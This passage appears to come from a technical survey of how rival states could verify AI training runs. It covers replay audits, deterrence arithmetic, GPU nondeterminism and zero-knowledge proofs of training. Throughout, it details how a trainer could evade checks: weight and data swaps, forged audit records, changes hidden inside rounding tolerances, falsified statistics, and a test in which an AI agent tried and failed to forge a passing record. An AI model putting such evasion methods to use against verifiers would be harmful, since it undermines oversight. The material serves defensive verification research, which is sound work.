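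*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states could check an AI agreement, treats false alarms as a political problem as well as a technical one. Detection has few consequences if a trainer can plausibly blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft proposes extensive testing to learn what false alarms look like. It also proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice.

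### When a small chance of detection is enough

A verifier may not need to catch every swap if fear of detection deters the trainer. This argument in the working draft comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied covert adversaries, parties willing to cheat only if they can stay undetected. Such a party has a reason to stay honest when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating.

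Xia and colleagues give a version in which the trainer keeps the gain only if the audit misses the cheating. With a detection probability P, a gain G and a penalty F, cheating has a negative expected payoff when

F/G > (1 − P) / P

At a 1 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. At 9.6 percent, about 9.5 times is enough, and at 63 percent the penalty can be smaller than the gain. Xia and colleagues assume that someone can enforce the penalty and that the trainer cares only about the average outcome. They haven't tested whether such penalties change anyone's behavior.

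*OVIG* uses a deposit that the trainer loses by failing the audit. To make honesty the better choice, the deposit has to cover the computing costs that cheating would save, the auditors' pay and the trainer's other benefits from cheating. The audit must also reject dishonest trainers more often than honest ones. If cheating trainers lose the deposit 1 percent of the time and honest trainers lose it 0.9 percent of the time because of hardware errors, honesty lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, and the deposit would have to be more than 1,000 times the gain from cheating.

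Deterrence is strongest against violations that continue. The working draft focuses mainly on a state that secretly uses approved models for forbidden purposes. Such use gives the verifier new chances to find evidence every day. Similarly, if a trainer swaps weights in 100 separate runs, a verifier who replays 1 percent of each run has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one swap. But a trainer who wants only one hidden model needs only one swap, and faces a 1 percent risk of being caught. If the penalty is no larger than the gain from the swap, the verifier would have to replay more than half the run to deter that trainer.

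## What replay audits have caught in experiments

Later replay audits follow the design of Proof-of-Learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021. The trainer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and records the data used between them. The verifier reruns some of the stretches between checkpoints, prioritizing those with large weight updates, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Later work cited in *SciCheck* found that a trainer could forge records that pass this check.

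Four systems from 2026 also rerun selected stretches, but the trainer has to commit to its results before it learns which ones. Their developers tested them by cheating on purpose:

| System | Size of models (weights) | Data swap tested? | Weight swap tested? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | Yes, one batch | Only in simulation and on a toy model | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion |
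| *SciCheck* | 0.1 to 0.5 million | Altered labels only | No | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining, for the verifier |
| Liu and Sharma | 100 million for the attacks, up to 2 billion for speed | Yes | Random changes to weights | Up to 1.19 times the training time |
| *OVIG* | Up to 4 billion, mostly frozen | Altered inputs only | No | 14% more computation |

### Training on the wrong data

Xia and colleagues built their system for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model. In a real run on a model with 1.5 billion weights, they swapped a batch, and the verifier rejected the record. Their full design uses membership proofs to link each batch to the dataset root, but the prototype checks each batch's hash and position instead. Those checks are enough here because the client supplied the dataset, so the auditor can look up the right batch. A verifier who isn't allowed to hold the data would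 need the membership proofs.

Their most complete demonstration, on a model with 7 billion weights, included neither kind of swap. Before a 100-step run, they planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the update's size at step 35 and a skipped weight update at step 51. After the provider had sealed its record, the verifier selected ten steps at random to check. It accepted the first seven, then stopped at step 35, where the provider had reported an update of size zero and the rerun gave about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The verifier also rejected steps 19 and 51 in separate checks aimed at them. The random audit used only one draw of steps, so it shows that the parts of the system work together but doesn't give a detection rate.

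*SciCheck* has far more runs (2,700) on far smaller networks. One network sorts signal from background in physics data, one tells cats from dogs, and one compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits. To simulate unauthorized data, the researchers altered 10, 30 or 50 percent of the training records, flipping the labels or, for the digits, inverting the images. The verifier rejected every run with altered data.

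That was an easy test because almost every step was false. Each batch held 128 records, about 13 of them altered on average even at the lowest setting, so any segment the verifier picked would have exposed the run. The researchers did not test a swap confined to one batch, or training on an entirely different dataset.

Fabricated runs, in which the scientist trained for only part of the run and invented the rest of the record, were harder to catch. When the verifier checked ten segments, it accepted 31 to 47 percent of the runs missing a tenth of the training, 2 to 4 percent of those missing three tenths, and none of those missing half.

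*SciCheck* summarizes its results with the F1 score, which combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected. A perfect verifier would score 1, and one that rejected every run in these tests would score 0.40. The overall scores for the three networks were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976, but these averages include the easy cases. When a tenth of a run was fabricated, the scores were between 0.64 and 0.79.

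The verifier's work took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once. Most of that went into a reference run, which the verifier used to build a statistical screen for suspicious gradients. Rerunning the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. On two of the networks, the reruns alone did as well as the whole system, and on the third they did slightly better because the screen rejected some honest runs. The screen therefore added little here, although the verifier also used the reference run to set the tolerance for rounding error.

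Liu and Sharma replaced, added and removed training sequences in runs of a 100-million-weight language model. Their program recomputed 1 percent of the steps and detected the changes with near certainty when the number of altered sequences was large enough to poison a model, according to earlier research. The measured detection rates closely matched the theory. This is the best direct evidence on data swaps in language-model pre-training. But the researchers spread the changes evenly over the run, which gave the program many false steps to find. If a trainer put all the altered sequences into one batch, a 1 percent check would usually miss them.

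The tests of *OVIG* measured how small a change the verifier can detect. The models included the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Qwen3-4B, though the researchers trained only a small part of Qwen3-4B. In each test, 200 of 1,000 intervals contained a violation. The verifier checked all 1,000 and flagged all 200 violations and nothing else. For the language models, the data violation was a change to a single token. When the verifier compared single steps in Qwen3-4B, the resulting differences were typically about 700 times the tolerance. The verifier also caught a provider that left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient or computed at lower precision than it had declared.

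The verifier checked every interval, so these results don't measure the chance that a verifier checking only some intervals would select a false one. They show that a very small data swap can be recognizable when the verifier checks the interval containing it.

### Replacing the weights

In none of these tests did the researchers pause a real run, load a model they had trained elsewhere and continue.

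Xia and colleagues only simulated swapping in a different base model, using software that decides in advance which steps count as false. Their closest test to a real weight swap used a toy two-layer network. In a 20-step run, the provider invented the update at step 7 without computing any gradients. A public source of randomness then selected steps 6, 7 and 13 for checking. The verifier accepted steps 6 and 13 and rejected step 7.

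Step 13 passed even though the false update at step 7 had already changed the model, because the verifier reran step 13 from a checkpoint saved after step 10, and everything from there on was correct. If the draw had included step 13 but no step whose replay passes through step 7, the audit would have missed the false update.

A second test on a toy network showed why the verifier must replay every step since the last checkpoint. Step 7 was again false, and the researchers forged the evidence for steps 8 and 10. An earlier version of the verifier, which didn't require that full replay, accepted the forgeries, but the corrected version rejected them.

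Liu and Sharma altered the weights of a 100-million-weight model, at random throughout the model in some tests and only in particular parts of it in others. Their sketches, the compressed summaries that they hash in place of the full weights, revealed the random changes almost every time. In the tests on particular parts, the sketches missed only changes that had almost no effect on the model's output.

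The researchers also tried to evade detection by the sketch. Its random matrix is public, so they used an optimizer to look for altered models that behaved differently on chosen texts but had almost the same sketch. The sketch still exposed every altered model in their published results. Keeping the sketch close to the original also made it hard to change the model's behavior on the chosen texts without making it perform worse on ordinary ones.

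For a swap inside a training step, however, the sketch helps only if that step is among the 1 percent that the program recomputes.

The mathematical guarantee is even weaker for a change designed to leave the sketch unchanged, because the program can then catch it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. With 10 sketch numbers per 1,000 weights, such a change may alter as few as 11 weights. In a model with 100 million weights, the guaranteed chance of catching it is therefore 1 percent of 11 in 100 million, or about one in a billion. Any confidence that the sketch can withstand a careful cheater must rest on the experiments, which cover one model size and a few kinds of attack.

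In *OVIG*, each interval starts from the committed state in which the previous one ended, so a provider can't load new weights between intervals without changing the record. A swap inside an interval should produce very different gradients when the verifier reruns that interval, but the researchers didn't test this. Their procedure also compares the optimizer's memory, but they treat attacks on that memory as out of scope. A provider could use such an attack to bring in new weights indirectly, so this part of the check needs testing too.

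### Would a large jump stand out?

A verifier who knew how far the weights actually moved at each step could go directly to the step where a swap happened, instead of relying on chance to select it. Whether the verifier can know this depends on who measures the movement.

Xia and colleagues built a system in which the auditor uses the provider's reports to rank training steps by how unusual they are. To test the ranking, they trained a 7-billion-weight model six times, for 200 steps each. In three runs they quadrupled the learning rate at five steps each, and in the other three they skipped five updates each. The 15 percent of steps ranked most unusual included 9 of the 15 steps with the higher learning rate but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates.

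They then measured how much time the ranking saves, using 100-step runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model. For each violation, they calculated how many checks would give at least a 90 percent chance of selecting a false step, with and without the ranking:

| Violation | False steps among the highest-ranked | Checks without ranking | Checks with ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
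| Learning rate × 4 at five steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The researchers calculated these numbers knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know. They also timed all the audits on the same honest run, so that an early rejection wouldn't make an audit look faster. The ranking reduces the work for violations it picks up, but an auditor can't know in advance whether it faces one of those.

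A provider that swaps the weights has no reason to report the jump honestly. When the researchers replaced the reports for five false steps with ordinary-looking values, none of the five ranked high. The auditor then needed 92 checks for a 90 percent chance of selecting one, compared with 74 if it had ignored the ranking. *SciCheck* has the same weakness because the scientist supplies the numbers for its statistical screen, including the size of each weight update. When the researchers filled the gaps in fabricated runs with slightly altered statistics from honest training, none of the statistical detectors they tried did much better than chance.

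A verifier with access to the saved checkpoints could check the reported update sizes without rerunning any training. The distance between two checkpoints can't exceed the sum of the sizes of the updates between them. In the 7-billion-weight run, the provider saved a checkpoint every five steps. If it reports five updates of size 0.085, the weights can have moved by at most 0.425. If the distance between the two checkpoints is actually 5, at least one report is false, and the verifier knows which five steps to rerun.

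This test would miss a swap small enough to fit within the reported total. A trainer could also spread the swap over many steps, but that would create many false steps for a random audit to find. The verifier would have to read every checkpoint. That is easy for this form of fine-tuning, where each checkpoint was about 61 megabytes, but much harder in pre-training, where one checkpoint of a leading model can reach terabytes.

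Weight sketches could also show how large a jump was. A sketch that keeps 10 numbers for every 1,000 weights shrinks the length of a typical change to about a tenth, so a large change in the weights would also produce a large change in the sketch. But the records in the system built by Liu and Sharma contain only a hash of each sketch, so a reader can tell that the weights changed but not by how much.

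Publishing the sketches themselves would solve this, but they would take up a lot of storage. For a model with 2 billion weights, a 1 percent sketch has 20 million numbers, or about 80 megabytes at four bytes each. Over 100,000 steps, that adds up to 8 terabytes. Having the program that computes the sketches also record the distance between successive ones would take less storage.

That program runs on the trainer's machine. It contains a small obfuscated virtual machine that signs the records and checks the surrounding software for tampering. The virtual machine's code and keys are meant to be too well hidden for the trainer to copy or alter. The trainer controls everything else, including the training script, the data pipeline and the storage.

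Liu and Sharma call the security of this component an engineering assumption. They gave an AI agent, based on the model Kimi K3, a copy of the software and eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and the agent failed. They have not commissioned a full professional security audit, and a company or government could spend months on the same task. If the component's protection fails, the sketches and any jump sizes it reports are no more reliable than the trainer's statements.

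### Why small tolerances matter

Two computers can follow the same instructions and get different results if they add numbers in a different order. Suppose each keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. The first adds from left to right, so 1.00 plus 0.004 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. The second adds the two small numbers first to get 0.008, then adds 1.00 to get 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

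A verifier who allows for such differences between GPUs can't tell whether honest rounding or a small deliberate change has used up the allowance.

*SciCheck* measures a segment's error as the distance between the rerun's final weights and the recorded weights, divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The verifier sets the error limit by rerunning segments of its own honest training. For the network that tells cats from dogs, this limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one dishonest run, the scientist had computed only the first 35 steps of a 50-step segment. The verifier happened to draw this segment and measured an error of 0.58, but accepted the segment because the limit for that run was 0.65.

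A complete weight swap would usually exceed even a loose limit. A loose limit matters more for small changes that a trainer repeats or aims at a particular behavior, such as a backdoor.

*OVIG* tests how much harm an attacker can do while staying within a check's tolerance. During training, the researchers pushed models toward chosen wrong answers as strongly as each checking method would allow. They picked the 100 examples that the model got right by the narrowest margins, which gave the attacker the best chance. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of the 100 answers from Qwen3-4B.

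They compared two ways of setting the tolerance. One measures the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights, as in Proof-of-Learning. Rounding differences build up over a long interval, so the permitted distance has to grow with its length:

| Steps between checkpoints | Answers changed under the weight-distance check (Qwen3-4B) | Answers changed under *OVIG*'s check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
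| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

On the image classifier ResNet-152, the attack changed 60 percent of the answers under the weight-distance check even with one-step intervals.

In *OVIG*'s own check, the verifier reruns an interval and then computes the gradient for the same batch twice, once with its own final weights and once with the provider's. It compares the two gradients entry by entry and looks at the whole spread of differences, because an average could hide a large change in a few entries. To set the limits, the researchers measured the differences between honest reruns on ten types of GPU and tripled them as a safety margin. Without the margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps. With it, limits set on one dataset rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest intervals on another.

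These are good results for a verifier who can't use the provider's hardware. But the attack lasted only 100 steps, and a provider training for a million steps has many more chances to deviate within the limits. The researchers describe the limits as empirical and warn that they may not hold after a substantial change to the model, software or hardware.

The 14 percent overhead is an estimate for a run of one million steps, based on measured computing times. It assumes that five committee members each replay 5 percent of the run in intervals of 2,000 steps. If each replayed 1 percent instead, the overhead would be about 3 percent. The estimate covers fine-tuning of only 25 million weights, so it's a poor guide to the overhead of checking a full pre-training run.

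Exact replay leaves an attacker no tolerance to exploit, but every part of the system has to support it. Liu and Sharma's program saves memory by discarding the old weights after each step, then recovers them for checking by subtracting the update from the new weights. Because the numbers are rounded, this doesn't always give back the exact original weights. In their experiments, two sketches count as different only if they differ by more than about one part in 100,000, but the written protocol compares hashes, which match only if the values are identical. An implementer would need to keep the old weights for an exact comparison, or compare the sketches themselves.

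### Making two machines agree

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) developed a way to get identical results from different GPUs, which starts with rounding more coarsely. If two GPUs compute 2.4301 and 2.4302, rounding to two decimal places gives 2.43 on both. But if they compute 2.4349 and 2.4351, one rounds to 2.43 and the other to 2.44. The trainer therefore records its rounding decisions, and the auditor follows them where the two would otherwise disagree.

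Such disagreements were rare in their tests, where the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step. The auditor should follow the trainer's record only when its own value lies very close to a rounding boundary. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could use the record to dictate results. With their unoptimized prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storing the decisions takes a lot of space for large models. *OVIG* calculates that in its setting this method would need more than 1,100 times as much storage as its own method.

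More recent work prevents the disagreements from arising. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where one machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine also give that result. Many software frameworks offer determinism as a setting. To achieve reproducibility, they wrote their own versions of the basic operations, which run on ordinary processors and on Nvidia and Apple GPUs.

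Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, which makes it slower. It also rounds after each multiplication and again after the following addition, because some machines combine the two operations and round only once. Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes the other machines do the same. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. An auditor can therefore use a single consumer machine to replay a step that a large cluster computed.

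The developers of OPEN-1B expect the public to share the work of auditing the model. They released a checkpoint for every 100 steps and the software to replay any step. No volunteer could rerun the whole training, but many could each certify a few steps until together they had covered all of them. Complete coverage would catch a single false step that a random sample could miss, as long as the auditors are honest and enough take part. It also requires the developer to publish the data and weights.

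Xia and colleagues' system relies on determinism, so the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. With that setup, they replayed 2,100 steps of models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. When they multiplied the same matrices on a GPU and a CPU, between 0.04 and 0.2 percent of the entries differed. They suggest that audits across different hardware could build on Hawkeye, a 2026 system that exactly reproduces Nvidia GPUs' matrix multiplications on a CPU.

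Estimates of how much determinism slows a run vary widely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-weight model. Xia and colleagues, fine-tuning a model of that size, measured 13 percent for texts of 512 tokens, 26 percent for 1,024 and 50 percent for 2,048. The two groups used different setups, so 8.2 percent may be achievable but isn't an upper limit.

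Attention probably explains much of the growth, since its share of the computation rises with text length. During the backward pass, many parts of the GPU add their results to the same gradient. The fastest method adds each result as soon as it is ready. A deterministic method has to add them in a fixed order, so some parts of the chip sit idle while they wait. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic setting reduces throughput by up to 37.9 percent. It presents schedules that start the calculations in an order that shortens the waiting, making the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast.

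## Proofs that cover every training step

A verifier who checks a random sample of steps will usually miss a weight swap that makes only one step false. A zero-knowledge proof of training can cover every step, and the verifier doesn't have to repeat any of them. *ZKBoost* (2026), a proof system for models made of many decision trees, defines three properties such a proof needs. An honest trainer can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. A trainer can produce an accepted proof only if it knows a dataset from which the declared training yields the committed model. The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond their commitments.

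Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a particular answer. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step, often uses random numbers and takes far more computation.

### How a recursive proof links the steps

The simplest approach is to prove each step separately, as Sharma's thesis does for linear and logistic regression. At the largest size tested, each proof is about 80 kilobytes and takes the verifier about half a second to check. For a run of 100,000 steps, the verifier would receive 8 gigabytes of proofs and spend about 14 hours checking them.

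A recursive proof avoids this. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a later proof can show that the check succeeded. Let S(0) be the committed initial training state and S(t) the state after t steps. The trainer then builds up the proof as follows:

- Proof 1 shows that step 1 correctly turns S(0) into S(1).
- Proof 2 shows that a valid proof 1 exists for S(1), and that step 2 correctly turns S(1) into S(2).
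- Proof t shows that a valid proof t−1 exists for S(t−1), and that step t correctly turns S(t−1) into S(t).

If the verifier accepts proof 1,000, all 1,000 steps are correct, and the verifier never needs to see the other 999 proofs.

Trainer B, which uses undeclared test questions at step 500, can produce proofs 1 to 499. It can't produce proof 500, because the batch isn't the scheduled one, and without proof 500 it can't produce any later proof. It has to return to S(499) and continue with the scheduled batch. A weight swap fails in the same way. If the one-weight model reaches 2.9 in step 1 and the trainer starts step 2 from 4, proof 2 needs a valid proof 1 that ends at 4, and there isn't one. To produce the missing proofs in either case, the trainer would have to break the proof system or the hash function. Checking ten of the 1,000 steps at random would have only a 1 percent chance of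 catching either swap.

The proof covers the committed states and doesn't restrict what the trainer runs on its machines. Trainer B can still train on the test questions, but it can't finish a proof for the resulting model.

Extending one proof after every step is slow, so some systems join proofs in a tree. The trainer first proves each step separately and can spread this work across many machines. It then joins a proof from S(0) to S(1) with one from S(1) to S(2), which gives a proof from S(0) to S(2). Joining proofs in pairs this way reduces 10,000 single-step proofs to one in 14 rounds. Each join must check that the earlier proof ends in the state where the later one begins. Otherwise, the trainer could load new weights between the two.

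### What each step has to prove

A recursive proof is only as good as the statement it proves at each step. To exclude both kinds of swap, the statement needs five parts:

| Part of the statement | What the trainer could do without it |
|---|---|
| The dataset root | Train on records from outside the committed dataset |
| The scheduled batch | Choose committed records freely, repeating some and skipping others |
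| The previous training state | Start step 2 from a weight of 4, although step 1 ended at 2.9 |
| The update rule | Enter 4 as the result of step 1, although the correct result is 2.9 |
| The next training state | Prove the correct update to 2.9, then publish a root of 4 |

The training state has to include the optimizer's memory. The dataset root, the specification and the step number also have to pass from each proof to the next. Without the step number, the trainer could skip or repeat a step.

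A small gap in the update rule can be as serious as a missing part. While working on the verifier for linear regression, Sharma found that it didn't check whether the model's reported errors matched the committed answers, and added the check. In the one-weight model, the prediction is 6 and the answer is 9, so the error is −3. Without that check, a trainer could enter −6.67 instead and get a gradient of −20 and a new weight of 4, and every later calculation would be correct.

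*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has one of the most complete published statements of what a training proof establishes. The public inputs are the dataset root and fingerprints of the initial model and the training program. Each step's proof checks that the sampler drew the batch from the dataset and that the update followed AdamW (a version of Adam), and it links the model's fingerprints before and after the step. The authors also commit to the optimizer's two running averages and say that a hash chain links them between steps.

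But the paper's procedure for joining proofs lists only the model's fingerprints as values that must match. An implementer who followed that list would allow the optimizer's memory to change at every join. The paper also defines the model's fingerprint in two ways, once as a hash of the weights and once as a hash of the previous fingerprint and the latest update. Someone who has the finished weights can recompute the fingerprint only under the first definition.

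### Systems that people have built

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, an early practical system for neural networks, and tests it on an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. After each step, the trainer publishes a commitment to the new model and a proof that covers the whole run so far. The trainer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance. Each step took 22 minutes to prove, though a later paper gives 15 minutes for the same network. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes the verifier 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

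General-purpose recursion would take 43 times as long as Kaizen and use at least 224 times as much memory. The difference comes from sumcheck, a method that lets a verifier check a very long sum by asking for a few values at random points. Kaizen uses sumcheck to prove each training step and then combines the results recursively.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues describe their result as proof of correct training on a committed dataset. Such a proof rules out images from outside the dataset, but the description doesn't specify which 16 images each step must use. A verifier should therefore require each step's statement to include the scheduled positions.

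*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time. These networks use the same weights at every position and pass their internal state from one position to the next, so the proof has to follow the chain of calculations within each training step as well as the chain between steps. For a network with 12 million weights, each step took 70.1 seconds to prove. The final proof is 165 kilobytes, and the verifier checks it in 20 milliseconds.

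The table shows how long each system would take to prove 100,000 steps at its published speed:

| System | What it trains | Proving time per step | Final proof | Time to verify | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 22 minutes | 1.36 MB | 103 ms | 4.2 years |
| SUMMER | Recurrent text model, 12 million weights | 70.1 seconds | 165 KB | 20 ms | 81 days |
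| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* | LoRA additions to a language model | 16.8–31.2 seconds | 4.1–5.7 MB | Under 200 ms | 19–36 days |

The times for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* are for 2,048-token texts on a server with two to four GPUs. Doubling the text length raised the proving time from 16.8 to 40 seconds per step. Joining 10,000 step proofs into one took another 8.7 minutes. When the researchers changed the learning rate or one of the optimizer's settings during a run, the proof failed, as it should.

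These times are low for what the proof has to cover. In LoRA, the gradients for the added weights still depend on what the original layers compute from the batch. If the proof did not cover those results, a trainer could take them from a different batch. The paper's worked example includes the original weights in the calculation, but its formula for proof size counts only the added weights and part of the attention computation. Before relying on this system to detect data swaps, an implementer should confirm that it proves the original layers' arithmetic.

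For comparison, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, another proof system for LoRA, takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights. It proves one step at a time, so verifying a whole run would still require a way to link the steps.

The time per step also depends on how a system combines its proofs. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues report less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. Kaizen takes 22 minutes per update for a network of about that size. *zkDL* proves layers and steps together rather than in order, so much of the work can run in parallel. Kaizen instead produces an up-to-date proof after every step, so a verifier can follow the run as it happens.

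None of these systems has proved the full training of a large language model. Llama 3.1 405B has almost 34,000 times as many weights as the network in *SUMMER*. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, proving a single training step would take about 27 days on the same hardware.

### Fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic

A proof can cover every training step and still describe a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while GPUs train models with floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, some significant digits and an exponent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that earlier proof systems for machine learning first convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying every number by the same scale and rounding to a whole number.

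For example, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a scale of 2^14, or 16,384, by default. The one-weight model's starting weight of 2 becomes 32,768, and the learning rate of 0.1 becomes 1,638. With a gradient of −9, the new weight is

32,768 + 9 × 1,638 = 47,510

which stands for 2.8998. A GPU that stores the weight in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in training, has to round 2.9 to 2.90625. Both results are close to 2.9, but their hashes have nothing in common. The next step starts from slightly different weights, and over thousands of steps the two models can move further apart.

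A trainer could use fixed-point arithmetic for the training itself, so that the proof covers the actual model. The drop in quality may be acceptable for fine-tuning. In the tests in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 2 to 3 percent higher than without proofs. But developers of leading models would have to give up the arithmetic their GPUs are built for.

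The trainer could also train as usual and prove a fixed-point copy of the run. The verifier then has to accept some difference between the copy and the real model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* allows each updated number to lie anywhere within a set tolerance. A dishonest trainer can shift the numbers within that tolerance at every step, and recursion doesn't prevent this because each step still satisfies the statement being proved. In the *OVIG* experiments, small deviations within a tolerance on the weights were enough to change a model's answers. A tolerance in a proof therefore needs the same kind of testing as a tolerance in a replay audit.

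Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove that the GPU's own arithmetic was done correctly. Their proof would split each floating-point number into its sign, digits and exponent, treat these as whole numbers, and check the GPU's multiplication, addition and rounding. The proved result would match the GPU's result bit for bit, leaving no tolerance for a cheater to exploit. They estimate that one multiplication and addition would need about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

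The larger drawback is the loss of a mathematical shortcut. Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers. To check that C is the product of A and B, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. This check, called Freivalds' algorithm, avoids multiplying A by B again. For the queries in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the full product for 2,048 tokens takes about 550 billion multiplications, and the shortcut takes about 335 million.

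The shortcut relies on exact arithmetic. The two sides add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding can make them differ even if C is the correct GPU result. The verifier would then reject an honest trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check individual entries of C at random. A version of the shortcut that tolerates small rounding errors may be possible, and they estimate that their proofs would then take 10 to 100 times less computation. It would first need an error limit tight enough to separate rounding from deliberate changes. Training with 8-bit whole numbers would also restore the shortcut, but they know of no leading model pre-trained entirely that way.

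### The cost for a leading model

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that proving every multiplication in one training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 5.5 × 10^18 constraints. At their assumed speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, 1,024 GPUs would need about 170 years. Sampling entries reduces the number of constraints to 2.6 × 10^13, which gives their estimate of seven hours and $14,000 for a full genesis step. What they call a full-step proof therefore checks only a sample of the numbers in that step.

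At that price, proving each of 100,000 steps would cost

100,000 × $14,000 = $1.4 billion

for a training run that costs about $100 million. The 1,024 GPUs would be busy for 80 years. Meta's 16,384 GPUs would take five years, during which they couldn't train anything else. This is still a large improvement on older methods, which by an estimate that Baker and colleagues report would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

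The blueprint's authors therefore sample steps too. They suggest the following mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

| What the trainer proves | Number of proofs | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as the multiplication of two tables | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
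| A whole step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about a third of a percent of the training budget. Recursion can compress the sampled checks into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes, but it adds no coverage of other steps. Even if every check fell on a different step, nearly 90,000 steps would have no proof. The paper describes the weights as forming a chain, by induction, from the first root to the last, but that holds only if the trainer proves every link. With this mix, the verifier's chance of catching a swap is only that of a random check.

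The smaller proofs require little computation because they cover so little of the training run. Like the five checks in the two-machine example, they can miss both kinds of swap. For a swap confined to one step, the ten whole-step proofs matter most, and they have a 0.01 percent chance of covering that step.

The $14,000 figure is probably too low for a real step. It assumes 2,048 tokens, while a step in a large run processes millions. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so proving one entry takes longer as the batch grows. With 4 million tokens and the same number of sampled entries, the paper's formula gives about 60 times as many constraints, which would cost more than $800,000 per step. The trainer could instead prove the gradient for a few randomly chosen slices of the batch, but undeclared data in any other slice would then go unnoticed.

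Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion at the original estimate of $14,000 per step. If the rounding-tolerant shortcut worked, it would reduce that to between $14 million and $140 million. A government might consider the low end affordable for a few important runs, but the longer batches would make the proofs too expensive again unless the shortcut also made the sums in those batches cheaper.

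### Proofs about the finished model

The computation needed to prove a run grows with every step. A trainer can avoid this by proving a property of the final model instead, but the verifier then learns less about where the model came from.

For some simple models, the loss has a single lowest point, and the trainer can prove that the final weights are close to it. Suppose the committed dataset for the one-weight model holds two records, x = 3 with answer 9 and x = 1 with answer 5. The total loss is

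½(3w − 9)² + ½(w − 5)²

and its gradient is 10w − 32, which is zero at w = 3.2. Because the gradient changes by 10 for each unit of w, dividing its size by 10 gives the distance from the best weight. At w = 3.11, the gradient is −0.9 and the distance is 0.09. The trainer proves that it computed this gradient correctly over the whole committed dataset and that the distance is below an agreed limit. The proof takes one pass through the data, however long the training took.

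A swap during the run affects this proof only if it changes the final weight. The trainer could load a weight of 4 halfway through and still pass if later training brought the weight back near 3.2. That is acceptable if the verifier cares only about the final model, which is still almost the best fit to the committed data. If undeclared data leaves the weight at 4, the gradient is 8 and the distance is 0.8, and the trainer can't prove a smaller distance.

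This test doesn't work for large neural networks. Their loss has many low points, and models at different low points can behave differently, so a swapped-in model might be at one of them and pass the test. Developers also usually stop training a language model before it reaches any low point, so an honestly trained model could fail.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer proves how well a finished language model performs. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss. After the trainer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the texts to test the model on. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result without revealing the weights. The reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from separate tests of the main transformer operations, so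 a complete proof could take longer. The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers.

The proved statement contains no training data or training steps, even though the name stands for a proof of training. A model whose data or weights were swapped during training can therefore pass as easily as one trained without a swap. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their subject as the outcome of training.

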